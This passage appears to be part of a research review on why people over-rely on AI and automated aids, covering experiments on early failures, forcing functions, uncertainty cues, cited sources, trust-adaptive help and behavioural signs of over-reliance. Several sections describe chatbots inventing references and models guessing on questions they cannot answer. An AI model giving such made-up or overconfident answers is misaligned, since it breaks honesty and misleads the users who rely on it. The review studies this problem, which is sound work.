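| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, an early failure made students much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. But nearly all of the benefit came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen 20, the difference was one person, so this is weak evidence that an early failure still protects people after a long run of correct answers.

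The students' checking is better evidence. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had also seen the aid fail early looked at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Trust in the aid gradually recovered, but the gap lasted throughout the two-hour session, so people can regain trust in a system and still keep the habit of checking it.

However, checking did not always help. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Similarly, a chatbot user could open a link to a paper about coffee and sleep and not notice that it has nothing to do with dementia.

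The aid's mistakes were also easier to discover than a chatbot's. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair failed and the alarm stayed on. An invented reference gives the user no such signal, so a training course for chatbot users would have to point out the errors.

### Failures at one task and caution at another

Showing people one kind of failure may not make them careful about another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a similar simulation with 23 students. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong and to diagnose the fault.

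During training, one group of students saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, while the other group saw it work perfectly. The researchers told both groups that it could fail. In the main session, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Eighty percent of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them.

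Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, at about the same rate in both groups. Seeing the alarm fail had made students monitor the system more closely when the alarm was silent, but had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch for missed alarms.

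None of these remedies came closer than this to being tested on a change of task. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. That is possible for an aid with two functions, but nobody can demonstrate a failure for every task that people give a chatbot. A student who has been taught that chatbots invent references might still trust a chatbot's statistics as much as before.

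With only 23 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on diagnoses. The results also differ from Ishaan's experience, since false references made him doubt ChatGPT on other complex work. He may have seen that work as similar to providing references, whereas the students treated alarms and diagnoses as separate.

The untrained group also learned quickly from one real failure. When the aid missed a second fault, 22 percent of that group overlooked it, about the same as in the trained group. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, but these two experiments suggest that experiencing a failure can reduce it for the function that failed.

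### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think about a question before they accept an AI's answer. Psychologists call such steps "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar.

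A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing functions required participants to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
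| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without a forcing function, so people who had to think first, who did better when the AI was wrong, must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 67 percent of the questions the AI got right, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw suggestions immediately. The forcing functions therefore seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, although they raised accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong by more than they lowered it on the questions the AI got right.

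A forcing function could still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a false reference in a legal brief. But participants found the systems with forcing functions more complex, so a company that wants its chatbot to feel easy to use has a reason to leave them out.

Chatbots could also ask questions that prompt users to think. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which such questions made people better at spotting flawed claims. It also cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when checking is more worthwhile. This fits the earlier point that many people skip checks because they take effort.

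Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether their designs work after a long run of good experiences with an AI, or when the task changes. Participants used each design for only 13 questions, all about meals. Having to answer before seeing the AI's answer would also do little for someone who asks for references, because a person who could list the relevant papers would not need to ask.

### Expressions of doubt and warnings

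A chatbot could instead warn its users by expressing doubt about particular answers. *Is That Clear?* reports that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. But this helps only if the answers that sound uncertain are more likely to be wrong. In tests by Rathi and colleagues, the two Llama models were about equally accurate whether or not they sounded confident. Ibrahim and colleagues think people over-rely on current models partly because the models can't express uncertainty reliably.

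Showing a confidence figure did not clearly help in the experiment with meals either. Some of the people who saw suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Their results did not differ detectably from those of people who saw only the explanation.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admissions test or estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers tested three changes to a language model's advice:

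- a permanent disclaimer about relying on it
- highlighting on the words the model was least sure of
- advice that implied the answer without stating it.

All three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people better at relying on right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model. People who read a disclaimer may feel they have been careful, although it gave them no information about the answer in front of them.

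General warnings have had mixed results in other studies too. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction did not help, but the warning in the cell-classification experiment eventually reduced errors.

A warning about a particular task might work better, because it could give the poetry lover the knowledge they lack. "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to poems and references, whereas "This chatbot sometimes invents references, so look them up" gives the user a reason to check the references but not the poems. Peters suggests comparing warnings that appear at random with warnings that appear just before errors, which would show whether timing matters. To time its warnings this way, though, a real chatbot would first have to detect when an error was likely.

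The 400-person experiment compared ways of presenting advice. It was not designed to follow people through a long run of good advice or to test what happens when satisfied users move on to a new task.

### Links to sources

Links to sources make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look more credible. The evidence is divided on which effect is stronger. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while over-reliance was lower when answers included sources. It was also lower when a wrong answer's explanation contained inconsistencies, presumably because they alerted people to the error.

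Sources had a less favourable effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians answered medical questions alone and then with help from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

| When the physician and the model disagreed | No source judged to support the answer | At least one source judged to support it |
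|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who found a source supportive were far more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. The sources may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

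The two studies are compatible if sources help readers who notice that the sources don't support an answer, and harm readers who mistakenly think they do. People who receive explanations and sources can also become less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to *Is That Clear?*, so they may stop inquiring too soon.

Each physician in the physicians' study answered 16 questions, and the study did not include a long track record or a change of task. For someone looking for scientific literature, a working link mainly protects against invented papers.

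### Help that adapts to trust

The remedy that most directly targets over-trust varies the help users get according to how much they currently trust the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested it on members of the public who answered school science questions and on doctors who diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. Then they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

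Doctors with high trust in the AI accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when their trust was higher. The AI was right about 71 percent of the time and the doctors alone 74 percent, so a doctor who trusted it almost completely probably trusted it too much.

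Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. At these moments, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and people's final decisions became 8 to 20 percent more accurate. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer instead, which reduced under-reliance.

Always showing people reasons against the AI's answers worked less well. With an AI that overstated its confidence, highly trusting people did worse when they always saw such reasons than when they never saw any. People may stop reading the reasons carefully once they come with every answer.

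The adaptive approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. Thirty people used the ordinary model and 30 used one that adapted to their trust.

| When the person and the model disagreed | Ordinary model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust above 8: accepted a wrong answer | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Trust below 5: rejected a right answer | 65.1% | 44.4% |

Unlike a general fall in trust, this reduced both kinds of mistake. But highly trusting people still accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong answers. Arguments for or against an answer may also change how much people trust the AI later, so the people who reported high trust in one group may have differed from those in the other, which weakens the comparison.

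People with high trust also relied less on wrong answers when they had to wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

These experiments are more relevant to the poetry lover than most because they included people whose trust was high at the time. But each participant did only 30 problems, all of one kind, and learned the correct answer each time. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, and it had a large effect on reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

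Adapting to trust alone would also work poorly for a system that does many things. If a user trusted a chatbot highly because it wrote good poems, the chatbot would respond by arguing against those poems. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be fine when an AI is much more accurate than its user, and suggest comparing trust with the AI's trustworthiness. For a chatbot, that comparison would have to be separate for each task.

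### Detecting over-reliance

A chatbot that adapts to its user's trust would need to estimate that trust without asking after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the record of right and wrong answers. The best estimates correlated at only .51 with the trust people reported, and all five methods were poor at detecting very high or very low trust.

Researchers have also looked for signs of over-reliance in people's behaviour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and counted how many ended up in people's work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

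People who over-relied on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions, return to its answers repeatedly and paste whole sections with little editing. Those who relied on it less read the instructions carefully and edited what they pasted. Some people hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot about it, but then used the answer anyway.

A chatbot could use these patterns to decide when to step in, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether stepping in would help. The patterns are also only a sign of heavy reliance, which does harm when the answer is wrong. Someone who pastes an entire birthday poem unedited may simply like it. The chatbot's answers contained errors in all three tasks, so the study does not show what people do after a long run of good results on one task.

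Studies of visual attention have been less informative so far. Peters and two colleagues ran experiments using a task that measures how much visual information people take in and how they divide it between two images. Peters expected wrong AI labels to draw attention, which could have indicated healthy distrust. Instead, wrong labels reduced the total amount of information people took in, and this reduction was unrelated to how well they judged the labels. Peters concludes that the results provide rather little insight into healthy distrust.

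The same experiments sometimes let people see the images again before they answered, but hardly anyone did. This is discouraging for any remedy that relies on people to slow down voluntarily, although the length and complexity of the experiment may partly explain it.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge when they don't know something and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than they have.

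Under Anthropic's constitution, relying on AI is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to program, but someone who wants to improve their skills needs a different kind of help.

Unlike over-reliance, dependence can develop even when every answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning, and warn that people may lose the skills they need to judge how far to trust an AI. A student who never searches for literature may become worse at noticing when a chatbot has missed the most important paper.

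Models may not follow the guidance they are given on uncertainty. In the tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each guessed on at least half of the questions they could not answer correctly, although the results don't show how confidently the models worded their guesses. The companies' documents describe how the models should behave and don't report experiments on users, so they provide no evidence about people who have had good results with an AI for a long time or who are using it for a new task.

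If a chatbot did follow the guidance, it could help users in a way that a general disclaimer can't. A chatbot that declines to give a reference when it can't find one can show users that it is weak at finding references without making them doubt its poems.
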